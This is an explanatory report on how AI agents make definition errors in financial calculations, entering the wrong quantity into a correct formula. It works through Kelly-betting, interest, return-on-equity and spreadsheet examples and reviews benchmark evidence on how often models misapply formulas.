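# How AI agents misapply standard financial formulas, and how reviewers can detect it

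## What it means to use the right formula with the wrong quantity

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as web search, code or a spreadsheet to carry out a task over many steps. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) lists valuation memos, portfolio analytics, client calculators and regulatory reports among the work for which financial institutions are deploying language models. Financial tasks like these often end in a number, usually calculated with a standard formula. Each input to a formula, or parameter, has a definition that specifies exactly which quantity to use.

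An agent makes a definition error when it uses the right formula but enters a quantity that does not meet the definition of one of the formula's parameters. It might enter a company's year-end balance where the definition requires the average over the year, or a total payout where it requires a profit. The result is often believable in size. If nothing in the answer suggests that it might be wrong, it is a silent wrong answer, and the person who receives it has no particular reason to check it.

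### One bet and two meanings of "odds"

A betting formula makes the problem easy to see. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who has better information than the people offering the odds and who can bet again and again. The Kelly fraction is the share of the gambler's money to stake on each bet so that the money grows as fast as possible in the long run. For a bet that either loses the whole stake or pays a fixed profit, the formula is

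f = p − (1 − p)/b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the net win per dollar staked, meaning the profit without the returned stake.

Suppose a contract on a prediction market, where people trade claims on future events, costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the event happens. The bettor puts the chance at 60%. One dollar buys two contracts, which pay $2 if the bet wins. Subtracting the original $1 stake leaves a net win of $1, so b = 1. The formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/1, a stake of 20%. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent form for a contract with price q, (p − q)/(1 − q), which also gives 20%.

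Now suppose an agent takes "odds" to mean the total returned per dollar bet, including the stake. These gross odds equal 2 here, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.4/2 = 0.4, a stake of 40%.

Neither stake looks odd for a bet with a 60% chance of winning. But the contract still pays even money, whatever number the agent entered, so a win multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The expected growth per bet, measured in natural logarithms, is

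g = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

At a stake of 20% this is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about +0.020. At 40% it is 0.6 × 0.336 − 0.4 × 0.511, or about −0.002. After 100 bets with exactly 60 wins, a bettor who started with $1,000 has about $7,490 at the 20% stake and $783 at the 40% stake. The break-even stake is about 39%, so the 40% stake that comes from misreading one word is just large enough to turn growth into loss.

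Checking expected profit would not reveal the mistake. Every dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so the 40% stake doubles the average profit per bet, from 4% of the bettor's money to 8%. A small number of very lucky runs account for that higher average. Kelly gave the extreme case of a gambler who stakes everything on every bet, which maximises expected capital but, with probability one, leaves the gambler broke if the betting never stops. Checking units would not reveal the mistake either, since gross and net odds are both dollars per dollar. Testing a bet with no edge does reveal it, because the correct stake is then zero, while using gross odds gives a positive stake.

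This mistake is easy to make. Kelly's paper defines odds as the dollars returned for a one-dollar bet, "including that one dollar", which makes them gross odds. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses gross odds in its formula for the growth of a bettor's money and, on the same page, net odds in its formula for the stake on a single bet. Its agents bet on a simulated season of English football at decimal odds, which are gross, so they must subtract one from the odds before calculating the Kelly fraction. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote a staking function that did subtract one, but never ran it. The 40% stake therefore illustrates how a definition error works, but is not evidence that agents commonly make this one.

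Some agents do rely on the formula, however. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent that stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet because its probability is only an estimate. In the example, a quarter of the correct stake is 5%, which gives growth of about +0.009 per bet, while a quarter of the wrong stake is 10%, which gives about +0.015. The bettor's account would grow faster with the mistake than without it, so a good trading record would not show that the calculation was correct.

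### Five errors in one calculation

A definition error is one of the ways to get this stake wrong. The table shows an example of each, and the resulting growth when the true net odds are 1 and the true chance of winning is 60%.

| Error | What the agent does | Stake | Log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Enters b = 1 | 20% | +0.020 |
| Wrong formula | Stakes f = p | 60% | −0.085 |
| Definition error | Enters the gross odds, b = 2 | 40% | −0.002 |
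| Wrong value looked up | Reads the price of another contract, $0.40, so b = 1.5 | 33% | +0.010 |
| Wrong unit | Enters the profit as 100 cents per dollar, so b = 100 | 59.6% | −0.082 |
| Wrong arithmetic | Works out 0.6 − 0.4 as 0.02 | 2% | +0.004 |

The rule f = p is a real result of Kelly's, so it is easy to misapply. It applies to a gambler who spreads all their money over every outcome in proportion to its probability. In the example, that gambler puts 60% on the event and 40% against it. The 40% against cancels 40% of the bet on the event, leaving the equivalent of a 20% stake. An agent that bets 60% on the event without also betting 40% against it stakes three times the correct amount.

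All five mistakes in the table produce a stake between zero and 100%, so a range check on the output would miss them all. Unit errors are sometimes much more obvious. If the agent had entered the probability as 60 instead of 0.6, the formula would have returned a stake of 119 times the bettor's money.

Tools handle arithmetic errors best. When a model writes a short program and a computer runs it, the subtraction comes out right. But a program that runs perfectly can still contain "the wrong formula, binding, or convention", as Ko and colleagues point out. Binding is the step that matches each number to a parameter, and a definition error happens there. The code runs without error whether it sets b to 1 or 2.

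### Where the borders blur

Wrong formulas and definition errors are hard to tell apart, and published accounts of the Kelly formula show why. In *The Kelly Criterion* (2018), an article on the blog of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Alon Bochman describes looking for a short, non-technical account of how to apply the formula to something like a share. Most of the sources Bochman found gave the wrong formula, W − (1 − W)/R, where W is the chance of a gain and R is the size of the gain divided by the size of the loss. Bochman names Nasdaq, Morningstar and the *For Dummies* books among the sources that give it.

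That version is correct only when a losing bet loses the entire stake, as the $0.50 contract does. Shares usually lose part of their value. Let B be the fraction gained in the good case, A the fraction lost in the bad case, and k the share of the portfolio invested. A gain multiplies the portfolio by 1 + kB and a loss multiplies it by 1 − kA, so the quantity to maximise is

W ln(1 + kB) + (1 − W) ln(1 − kA)

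Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives WB/(1 + kB) = (1 − W)A/(1 − kA), and solving for k gives the correct formula:

k = W/A − (1 − W)/B

With A = 1 this reduces to the popular version.

Bochman's example is an investment with a 60% chance of gaining 20% and a 40% chance of losing 20%. The popular formula allocates 20% of the portfolio to it, while the correct one allocates 100%. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the 20% allocation doubled the investor's money and the 100% allocation multiplied it by 6.2. The larger allocation finished ahead in 79% of 1,000 such simulations. This mistake makes the investor invest too little, the opposite of the gross-odds slip.

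The article does not give the number of sources Bochman consulted, so "most" reflects one investor's experience of searching the web. It shows what is published online but offers no evidence about what language models learned from those pages.

A reader's comment from October 2023 beneath the article argues that the popular formula is right and that Bochman misread its output. According to the commenter, the formula gives the share of the portfolio that the investor stands to lose, which Bochman mistook for the share to invest. Both agree that a holding that can fall by 20% puts 20% of the portfolio at risk when it makes up the whole portfolio.

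To classify borderline cases, this report first gives each parameter the value its definition requires. If the formula then answers the question correctly, the error was in the inputs; otherwise, the formula was wrong too. Replacing 2 with 1 corrects the bet on the contract, so the original mistake was a definition error. In Bochman's example, W and R already have their proper values and the result is still 20%, so the formula is wrong for someone asking how much to invest.

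Input errors fall into three types. An agent makes a definition error when it enters a different kind of quantity from the one in the formula's definition, such as a closing balance instead of an average. It enters a wrong value when it takes the right kind of quantity from the wrong company, date or table row. It makes a wrong unit error when it enters the right quantity on the wrong scale.

A bad forecast is also a wrong value rather than a wrong quantity, because p stands for an estimate of the chance of winning, however poor. Gu and colleagues construct a market with three outcomes in which a forecaster is more accurate than the market price by a standard measure, but has an expected loss of 28 cents per dollar from Kelly betting. The Kelly formula treats the forecast as the true probability, so defining p correctly does not prevent such losses.

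Sometimes the question doesn't specify which quantity to compute. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) computes five answers, from 13.66% to 15.67% a year, to a query about an Indian mutual fund: "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" Each answer is correct under a different reading of the query, depending on the period, the fee plan, whether the fund pays money out, and whether the investor put money in all at once or every month.

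Professional usage can be just as unsettled. A convention is a choice that a formula's name leaves open, such as how often interest compounds. The convention for calculating free cash flow is disputed. Companies typically subtract capital expenditure from cash from operations, but Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow* reproduces an answer in which the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn that the measure has no uniform definition and that its title does not describe how it is calculated. Two analysts can therefore report different free cash flows for the same company without either making an error.

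Yadav and colleagues offer a workable standard for such cases. An open choice matters only if changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance. When it does matter, the assistant should use what it knows about the investor, or else state the basis it adopted and name the main alternatives. It should ask a clarifying question only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when the data cannot provide an answer.

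In borderline cases, an answer that adopts a defensible convention and says so is correct, even if it differs from someone else's number. An answer that doesn't state its convention is at fault, but it has a definition error only if the question, the data labels or a governing standard had already settled which quantity to use. For example, the mutual fund plan returned 15.67% a year over five years on a single investment and 13.66% on monthly ones. If an investor says that they pay in monthly and the agent reports 15.67%, the agent has made a definition error. If the investor doesn't say how they pay in and the agent reports 15.67% without saying that it assumes a single investment, the fault is an unstated convention.

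### Share of failures and share of all answers

Much of the evidence on how often agents make these mistakes comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Many financial benchmarks compare the agent's number with a reference answer, which is treated as correct. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,350 questions of this kind, including one about IBM's lowest ratio of liabilities to assets between 2019 and 2021. An agent has to identify the formula, find the figures on the web and do the calculation, using search and Python over repeated steps. Other benchmarks have no reference answer. In the football simulation of Grady and colleagues, an agent makes 500 to 1,000 tool calls over a season, and its score is the logarithmic growth of its money.

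Error rates from such tests are easy to misread when they are percentages of failed answers rather than of all answers. Yang and colleagues drew 300 failed cases, 100 from each of three agents, and labelled the first error in each. In 4.8% of them, about 14 cases, the formula was partly wrong, typically because the agent left out or swapped an accounting item or used a closing balance where the formula required an average. The best system in the study got only about 40% of its final answers right. If about 60% of answers fail, this type of error affects about 2.9% of all answers (4.8% of 60%). This estimate is rough because the sample pools three agents with different failure rates.

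The two rates can also move in opposite directions, since an error's share of failures may rise only because agents have stopped making other mistakes. Faulty data, such as a figure from the wrong table entry, accounted for 87.7% of the failures. If the agents had retrieved all their data correctly and nothing else had changed, partly wrong formulas would have made up 39% of the remaining failures, with the same number of cases.

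The true figure for definition errors could be above or below 4.8%. The 4.8% includes both closing balances used in place of averages, which are definition errors under the repair rule, and missing accounting items, which are wrong formulas. Some of the errors counted as wrong table entries may also be definition errors, if the agent picked a line that measures something else.

When a system can decline to answer, its error rate also depends on whether the denominator is all questions or only those it answered. Ko and colleagues divide silent wrong answers by all questions, and report accuracy separately for the questions the system answered. Their system answered 84% of 250 well-posed questions and was right on 96.7% of those. Its silent-wrong rate was 2.8% of all questions but 3.3% of the answers it gave. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who already has an answer. The silent-wrong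 count includes wrong numbers that came with a warning, and leaving those out would lower the 2.8% to 1.6%.

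## Benchmarks of single financial questions

The most direct way to look for definition errors is to ask a model a self-contained question with a known answer and work out the cause of any wrong answer. The question usually comes with the figures or document the model needs, which removes most of the searching that caused so many failures in the study by Yang and colleagues. Six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 ask such questions and include some analysis of the wrong answers. Estimates of how often strong models misapply a formula or rule range from about 2% of answers on one set of financial calculations to between 15% and 21% on questions about credit card contracts. Definition errors are only part of these totals.

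### The questions and the margin for error

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,238 questions. The researchers took 1,330 from four public datasets and corrected many of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the other 908, each based on a financial function, such as one that calculates a fund's net return, and experts checked the results. An answer counts as correct only if it is within 0.2% of the reference answer.

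One question concerns a hedge fund that starts the year with $120 million and earns 35%. The fund charges a management fee of 2% of year-end assets, then an incentive fee of 20% of what remains above a 5% minimum return. Year-end assets are $162 million, so the management fee is $3.24 million and $158.76 million remains. A 5% return would bring the fund to $126 million, so the excess is $32.76 million and the incentive fee is $6.55 million. The investors' net return is 162 − 3.24 − 6.55 − 120, or $32.21 million.

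Suppose a model charged the 2% on the opening $120 million instead. The management fee would be $2.40 million, the incentive fee $6.72 million and the net return $32.88 million. This definition error changes the answer by 2.1%, so the answer would count as wrong with a margin of 0.2% but correct with a margin of 5%.

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) has 290 question templates on 58 financial topics. Each template is filled with ten sets of numbers, making 2,900 questions. The benchmark uses a 5% margin of error because auditors generally treat smaller deviations as immaterial.

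The other four benchmarks draw on different material. *XFINBENCH* (Zhang, Cao and Liao, 2025) contains 4,235 questions adapted from exercises in three graduate finance textbooks, and 1,679 of them require a calculation. *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) takes its 855 quantitative questions from market data, university courses and professional exams. For *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted 7,500 questions about the regulatory filings of 43 companies, and people checked the questions. Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) recruited people with expertise in finance and machine learning to write 1,800 questions about real credit card agreements for *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*.

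Four of the studies give numbers for misapplied formulas or rules:

| Study | Models tested | Best accuracy | Answers labelled | Formula or rule misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 13 | 89.1% on hard questions (o1) | 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 21 (26%) |
| Xie and colleagues | 26 | 84.7% (GPT-4.1) | 200 answers, right and wrong, from each of six models | 17 to 62 per model (8.5% to 31%) |
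| Zhang and colleagues | 18 | 67.3% (o1) | 400 answers, right and wrong, from o1 | At most 179 (45%) |
| Hiray and colleagues | 11 | 79.2% (GPT-OSS-120B) | 50 wrong answers from GPT-OSS-120B | 35 (70%) |

People did the labelling in all four. The percentages in the last column are shares of wrong answers in the first and last rows, and shares of all answers in the middle two.

### Rates per answer

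Tang and colleagues sorted wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, into four types: misunderstanding the problem, applying the wrong formula, extracting the wrong number from the question, and miscalculating. They scored the difficulty of each question from the program that solves it, using ln(o) + ln(l + p), where o is the number of operators, l the number of lines of code and p the number of pairs of parentheses.

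Formula errors made up more of the failures as questions became harder. Multiplying that share by the failure rate gives the rate per answer:

| Questions | Wrong answers | Formula errors among the labelled failures | Formula errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 easy | 10.8% | 1 of 20 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 medium | 10.2% | 6 of 20 | 3.1% |
| 238 hard | 14.7% | 14 of 40 | 5.1% |

Over the whole benchmark this comes to about 48 answers (5.4 + 30.6 + 12.2), or 2.2% of 2,238.

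The failure rates in the table are for runs in which the model wrote a program and a computer ran it, because Tang and colleagues say the 80 failures came from those runs. But the model's accuracy of 85.3% in those runs leaves only 35 failures among the 238 hard questions, and Tang and colleagues labelled 40. When the model worked in text instead, it scored 83.2%, which leaves 40. If the 80 failures came from the text runs, the overall rate is 2.0%, which hardly changes the estimate.

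The small samples are a bigger problem. Six formula errors in 20 failures and 14 in 40 are too close to tell apart. One formula error in 20 failures is compatible with a true share from about 1% to 24%.

Tang and colleagues also tried to reduce the calculation errors by having DeepSeek-R1 plan the solution and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn the plan into a program. Together, the models corrected 91.7% of the calculation errors and answered 87.8% of the hard questions correctly, leaving 29 failures. If all 14 formula errors remained, their share of the failures would rise from 35% to 48%.

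GPT-4o was more accurate when it was given the formula. Tang and colleagues built a library of more than 3,000 financial functions in Python, each with an explanation of its parameters. When GPT-4o received functions relevant to the question, its accuracy on hard questions rose from 83.2% to 91.6%. When it instead received passages from the encyclopedia articles used to build the library, its accuracy fell to 81.9%. However, the 908 new questions were developed from the same library, so GPT-4o may sometimes have received the exact function a question was based on.

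Xie and colleagues put the same 200 questions to six models and gave every answer, right or wrong, one label. Their rates are therefore shares of all answers and need no conversion. They labelled an answer "conceptual" if it broke a condition in the question or applied a rule or formula differently from the reference solution.

| Model | Answers with any error | Conceptual errors | Share of all answers | Share of errors |
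|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 9.5% | 49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 59 | 17 | 8.5% | 29% |
| Fin-R1 | 122 | 36 | 18.0% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 132 | 34 | 17.0% | 26% |
| Mathstral | 153 | 61 | 30.5% | 40% |
| Finance-Qwen | 180 | 62 | 31.0% | 34% |

Conceptual errors make up a larger share of failures for GPT-5-mini than for any other model, but its rate of conceptual errors across all answers is almost the lowest. Arithmetic and conceptual errors together account for 34 of GPT-5-mini's 39 failures and 53 of DeepSeek v3.2's 59. Finance-Qwen, the weakest model, also produced 31 answers that were too garbled to follow and 34 that relied on invented information.

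One of GPT-5-mini's conceptual errors shows how believable a wrong answer can be. The task was to rebalance a $60,427 portfolio so that a $47,408 holding would make up 80% of it. The model solved 47,408 + x = 0.8(60,427 + x) and got $4,668, which would be correct if the investor were adding new money. But rebalancing only moves money within the portfolio, so the total stays at $60,427 and the correct answer is 0.8 × 60,427 − 47,408, or $934. This is a definition error because putting the correct total into the equation fixes the answer.

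These rates may overstate the number of wrong results, because an answer with flawed working is labeled an error even if the final number is right. Mathstral's answers were free of error on only 23.5% of the 200 questions, but on the full benchmark its final number was within 5% of the reference answer 54% of the time.

The credit card questions produced the highest rate of misapplied formulas for a strong model. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. In 35 of them (70%), the model had recognised the right financial concept but applied the wrong formula or contract rule. Only seven contained a calculation error. The researchers don't specify which test setting the answers came from. The model failed 20.8% of the questions when it wrote programs and was allowed a 5% margin of error, and 30.0% when it worked in text and was allowed a 0.2%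 margin. Applying the 70% share to these failure rates means that between 14.6% and 21.0% of all answers had this error.

Credit card agreements make it easy to choose the wrong rule because they define several annual percentage rates (APRs), with separate ones for purchases, cash advances and late payers, along with minimum fees and exceptions. Hiray and colleagues analyzed GPT-OSS-120B's answers statistically and found that the odds of a correct answer were 74% lower when the question required a comparison, such as working out which of two fees applies. Each additional calculation step was associated with 39% higher odds of a correct answer.

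The model was also less accurate when it was given only parts of the contract. On a sample of 140 questions, accuracy within 5% fell from 85.5% with the full contract to 80.1% with eight retrieved excerpts. The excerpts sometimes left out a condition or exception that the calculation needed. An agent that searches a long document and reads only the best matches runs the same risk.

### One credit card error in numbers

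In one of the questions, a cardholder needs cash now, gets paid in 15 days and wants to spend no more than $200 on paying back the withdrawal. The card charges a 5% fee on cash advances and an APR of 29.24%. If W is the amount withdrawn, the reference solution is

W × 1.05 × (1 + 0.2924 × 15/365) = 200

The bracket equals 1.0120, so W = 200/(1.05 × 1.0120), or $188.21.

Hiray and colleagues list using the purchase APR for a cash advance as a common error. Suppose the purchase APR is 19.24%. A model that uses this rate gets W = $188.98, which is 0.4% too high. Purchases also usually have an interest-free grace period, and a model that assumes one here gets 200/1.05 = $190.48. A cardholder who withdraws that amount will owe $202.40 after 15 days, $2.40 more than planned. Both answers would be marked wrong with a 0.2% error margin and correct with a 5% margin.

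Confusing simple and compound interest, another error on the list, makes almost no difference over such a short period, but it matters over a year. A debt of $1,000 at 29.24% accrues $292.40 in simple interest, but $339.48 if the interest compounds daily. A model that used simple interest would be 14% off if the question asked for the interest. If the question asked for the total owed, the model would answer $1,292.40 instead of $1,339.48, an error of 3.5%, which a grader allowing a 5% margin would accept.

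When GPT-OSS-120B wrote programs, 79.2% of its answers were within 5% of the correct value and 72.0% were within 0.2%. Some of the roughly 7% in between will be rounding errors, but small definition errors would also fall in this range.

### Definition errors outside the formula label

Rounding was a large problem for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that Zhang and colleagues tested in its September 2024 preview version. On calculation questions without tables, the model, working in text, matched the reference answer exactly 34.2% of the time and came within 0.5% of it 62.0% of the time. Three annotators compared 400 of its calculations with the textbook solutions, and a label required two of them to agree. The reasoning was sound in 55.2% of these answers, with no rounding error and no "knowledge misuse", meaning a wrong or incomplete formula. Knowledge misuse therefore affected at most 44.8%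 of them, and fewer if any of the remaining answers had only a rounding error.

To identify knowledge misuse, the annotators checked whether o1's formula differed from the textbook's. A definition error can pass that check.

A question that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o shows how such an error can be recorded under another label. A company sells 5 million shares to the public at $16 each, and the price rises to $19.50 within minutes. The company also pays $250,000 in indirect costs. GPT-4o gave the total indirect costs as $250,000. The reference answer is $17,750,000, which also includes the $17.5 million that the company gave up by pricing each share $3.50 too low. GPT-4o used a narrower meaning of "indirect costs" than the reference solution, and the annotators recorded a reasoning error. Its answer is defensible, because the question itself applied the term to the $250,000 and the textbook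 definition provided with the question did not mention underpricing.

Kang and colleagues describe a similar mixture of causes but don't count the errors from each. Models often pick a relevant formula, then make a mistake in the arithmetic, the units or matching their result to an answer option. GPT-5 scored highest among the models on the quantitative questions, with 55.0%, compared with 89.05% for human experts. Without counts, it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 45% error rate came from misusing formulas.

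In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, the main difficulty is finding the right facts in company filings and not mixing them up. Accuracy dropped by 18.6% when questions covered several years of one company's filings instead of a single document, and by 14.35% when they required comparisons between companies. Mismatched years and companies also became more common, and these are usually wrong values rather than definition errors. Three language models label the errors in this benchmark, choosing from 13 types in four groups: retrieval, generation, financial reasoning and comprehension.

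### Why the shares cannot be averaged

Misapplied formulas or rules account for 26% of the labelled failures in Tang and colleagues' sample, 49% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 70% of the credit card failures. Averaging these shares would not give a useful estimate.

Some studies allow an answer to have several labels, while others allow only one. Hiray and colleagues gave 82 labels to 50 answers. They labeled 35 answers for a misapplied formula or rule and 27 for a missed condition, such as a minimum fee, so at least 12 answers had both labels. If each answer could have only one label and the missed condition took priority, at most 23 answers would be labeled for a misapplied formula or rule. Because the sample is small, 35 out of 50 is compatible with a true share between about 56% and 81%.

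The rule for combining labellers' votes also affects how many answers are falsely labelled as errors. Jiang and colleagues keep an error label if any one of their three model judges assigns it, while Zhang and colleagues require two of three annotators to agree. Suppose each of three labellers independently reports a nonexistent formula error in 5% of answers. The one-vote rule would then falsely label 14.3% of answers (1 − 0.95³), and the two-vote rule would falsely label 0.7%.

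Some error labels are doubtful. Xie and colleagues illustrate computational errors with a GPT-5-mini answer that correctly multiplies 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 to get $6,693,751.51. They call the multiplication incorrect and put the correct total at about $6.68 million. If the model's total is wrong, one of the two numbers it multiplied must be wrong, and the label obscures an input error or earlier rounding.

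In other cases the reference answer is wrong. When Tang and colleagues checked the 1,330 older questions, they corrected the answers to 95 (7.1%) and clarified the wording of 113 more (8.5%). On one of the four datasets, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 71.0% to 83.5% after the corrections, even though marking had become stricter. Faulty questions were more common in the older datasets than formula errors were in DeepSeek-R1's answers to the corrected benchmark. Ko and colleagues later reused some of the *FinanceReasoning* questions to test VerifiQuant.

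Differing sign conventions cause similar trouble. GPT-5-mini once calculated a change as the new value minus the old, which is the usual convention. Xie and colleagues recorded this as a sign error because their solution subtracted the new value from the old.

The formula label would not measure definition errors even if it were applied perfectly. Under the repair rule, entering the purchase APR for a cash advance or including a fixed fee in the balance that earns interest is a definition error, while using simple interest where the contract compounds it is a wrong formula. Hiray and colleagues count all three kinds of mistake among the 35, without separate totals. They put other definition errors under "misunderstood the problem", such as computing the total interest when the question asks for the total owed. The number of definition errors among the 50 failures could therefore be well below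 35 or somewhat above it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

All the labelled answers come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and stronger models have since overtaken them. The evidence on o1 and DeepSeek-R1 is the oldest. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were released in August 2025, and DeepSeek v3.2 in September 2025. The rates describe those models, and current ones may do better or fail in different proportions.

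However, newer models did not always score higher within a benchmark. On Xie and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 got 82.0% of final answers right, slightly below the older GPT-4.1's 84.7%. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 83.1%, 82.6% and 83.3%. This narrow range could mean that the models share a persistent weakness. Some of the remaining "errors" could also be disputes over conventions or faults in the reference answers, which a better model would not fix.

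## Agents doing simulated financial work

The questions in those benchmarks usually included the figures the model needed. In real work, an agent has to interpret the request, find the data and set up the calculation, and it can pick the wrong quantity at any of these steps. Several tests published in 2026 imitate this kind of work. When agents constructed financial indicators from web data, definition errors affected between 3% and 14% of answers, depending on which error labels are counted as definition errors. When agents built whole spreadsheets, the strongest ones seldom failed at the construction itself, and most of their wrong results came from misreading the instructions or missing a choice that a professional would make by default.

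### From the name of an indicator to a number

Yang and colleagues based their 3,350 questions on 234 indicators, including company ratios such as return on equity, trading measures such as volatility, and economic statistics such as government debt relative to output. They score four stages separately: the formula, the collected data, the calculated indicator values and the final answer.

A language model gives the formula two points if it would match the reference for any valid input, one if the structure is right but, for example, a term is missing or a sum replaces an average, and none if the formula is wrong or absent. Most of the seven models scored above 70% at this stage. Accuracy was about 40% lower at the data stage.

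An agent can miscalculate return on equity, a year's profit divided by shareholders' equity, by using the closing balance instead of the average. Suppose a company earns $15 million while its equity grows from $80 million to $120 million. Average equity is $100 million, so the return is 15%, but an agent that divides by the closing balance gets 12.5%. If equity had grown only from $100 million to $102 million, the two methods would give 14.9% and 14.7%, and few reviewers would notice the difference. The mistake matters most for companies whose balance sheets are changing quickly.

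The researchers also gave three agents the formula and the raw data. Accuracy on company and economic indicators then generally exceeded 80% and was often close to 100%. Trading indicators remained difficult, especially in the harder questions, because many are calculated over a moving window of past prices. The agents received the formula and the data together, so this experiment does not test choosing a definition separately from finding figures that fit it.

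The results on economic indicators suggest that definition errors and data errors are hard to separate in practice. Models usually stated the right formula for these indicators, but most got fewer than 30% of the final answers right. Yang and colleagues attribute this to differences in reporting frequency, geographic coverage and seasonal adjustment. Seasonally adjusted and unadjusted series are different quantities, so an agent that picks the wrong one makes a definition error even when its formula is correct. An annotator could easily record that error as bad data.

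### A low and a high estimate

The labels on the 300 failed answers give a rough range for the rate of definition errors. The last column of the table assumes a 60% failure rate, the same as the best system's.

| Labels counted as definition errors | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partly wrong formulas | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| The above and wrong time windows | 15.0% | 9.0% |
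| The above and wrong unit conversions | 22.6% | 13.6% |

For an agent that fails 70% of the time, the range would be 3.4% to 15.8%.

If half of the partly wrong formulas only left out an accounting item, the low estimate would fall to 1.4%. The high estimate is too high because it counts every wrong time window and every wrong unit conversion. Using nine months' profit as a full year's is a definition error, but using last year's profit for this year's is only a lookup error, and mistaking thousands for millions is a unit error.

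Failures with other labels may include definition errors that neither estimate counts. Incorrectly retrieved data caused 50.1% of the failures. If the agent picked a line item that measures something else in a fifth of these cases, definition errors would affect another 6.0% of all answers. A missing field was the label for 19.8% of failures. An annotator might choose that label when an agent writes the correct formula with average equity but fails to find the opening balance and uses the closing balance instead.

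Labelling only the first error in each failed answer probably misses few wrong formulas, because agents choose the formula first. But it can miss later mistakes. If an agent reads the wrong company's accounts and then uses a closing balance instead of an average, only the first mistake gets a label.

The annotators also examined only failed answers, and a calculation with wrong inputs can still produce the right number. In *MBABench*, a test of building financial spreadsheets (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a Claude agent had to total four quarters of results. Its range of quarters was off by one, but the quarterly figures were so similar that its answers were still correct. A grader that compared only the answers would have passed the workbook, but a language model found the error by comparing the workbook with a reference solution.

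### Building a workbook from scratch

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBABench-2.0, a harder successor to that test, with 101 new tasks and an analysis of why agents fail. An agent receives a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, and must build a financial model to answer the questions. The researchers estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours for a modeller with at least three years' experience. They tested more than 20 agents, which combined eight language models with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools.

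A workbook passes only if all of the agent's answers match the reference answers, as judged by fixed rules. The top agents solved most of the easy tasks. The most accurate agent got 59% of workbooks right on tasks of medium difficulty or above, and 45% on the hardest tasks. When workbooks also had to meet standards for clarity, flexibility and presentation, the best pass rate was 16%.

A failure rate per workbook looks much worse than a failure rate per calculation. Suppose a workbook requires 50 separate choices and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. Only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of its workbooks will be completely right, so an accuracy of 59% is compatible with about one mistake in every hundred choices. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to report a pass rate for people, who also make errors in their workbooks, so the 59% does not show whether agents do worse than professionals.

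The researchers examined every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Comparing two differently defined gross profits |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Implementation errors | 11% | Modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46 |
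| Missing sense checks | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product exceed 100% |

Among the 12 agents that run Claude or GPT models, called frontier agents by Poeltl and colleagues, misreading and poor judgment caused 85% of failures. Among the eight other agents, misreading and poor judgment caused 52%, while errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 47%. According to the researchers, stronger agents make far fewer building and delivery errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment. Part of the contrast may come from the labelling, because an agent that leaves every answer blank gives no wrong answer that could reveal a misreading.

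If the most accurate agent fails for the same reasons as the frontier group as a whole, the two causes would account for failures in about 35% of its workbooks at medium difficulty or above (85% of the 41% that failed) and about 47% at the hardest level. These estimates could be slightly low, because the two causes account for almost all the failures of the very strongest agents.

Only some of these failures are definition errors. Under the repair rule, a failure is a definition error if the formula answers the question once its inputs are corrected. The salary and gross-profit mistakes fit this description. One agent used simple interest where the instructions asked for a Canadian compounding method, which is not a definition error because no change of inputs would turn one formula into the other. Other agents repaid debt only from cash and left an agreed credit line unused, which is a poor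 modelling decision rather than a misread parameter.

### A salary, a gross profit and a valuation date

An employee who earns $6,000 a month and is paid twice a month should receive $3,000 each payday. Agents that misread the instructions entered the full monthly salary for each payday, so the calculated pay came to $12,000 a month. The formula, pay per payday multiplied by the number of paydays, is correct. The error is in the first input, which is defined as half a month's pay.

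The gross-profit mistake can reverse the conclusion about whether a company met its budget. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, direct costs of $60 million and other operating income, such as rent from a spare building, of $5 million. Its budgeted gross profit is $42 million, excluding other operating income. By that definition, its actual gross profit is $40 million, $2 million below target. An agent that includes the other income reports $45 million, $3 million above target. The subtraction is correct in both cases, and both actual figures are equally believable.

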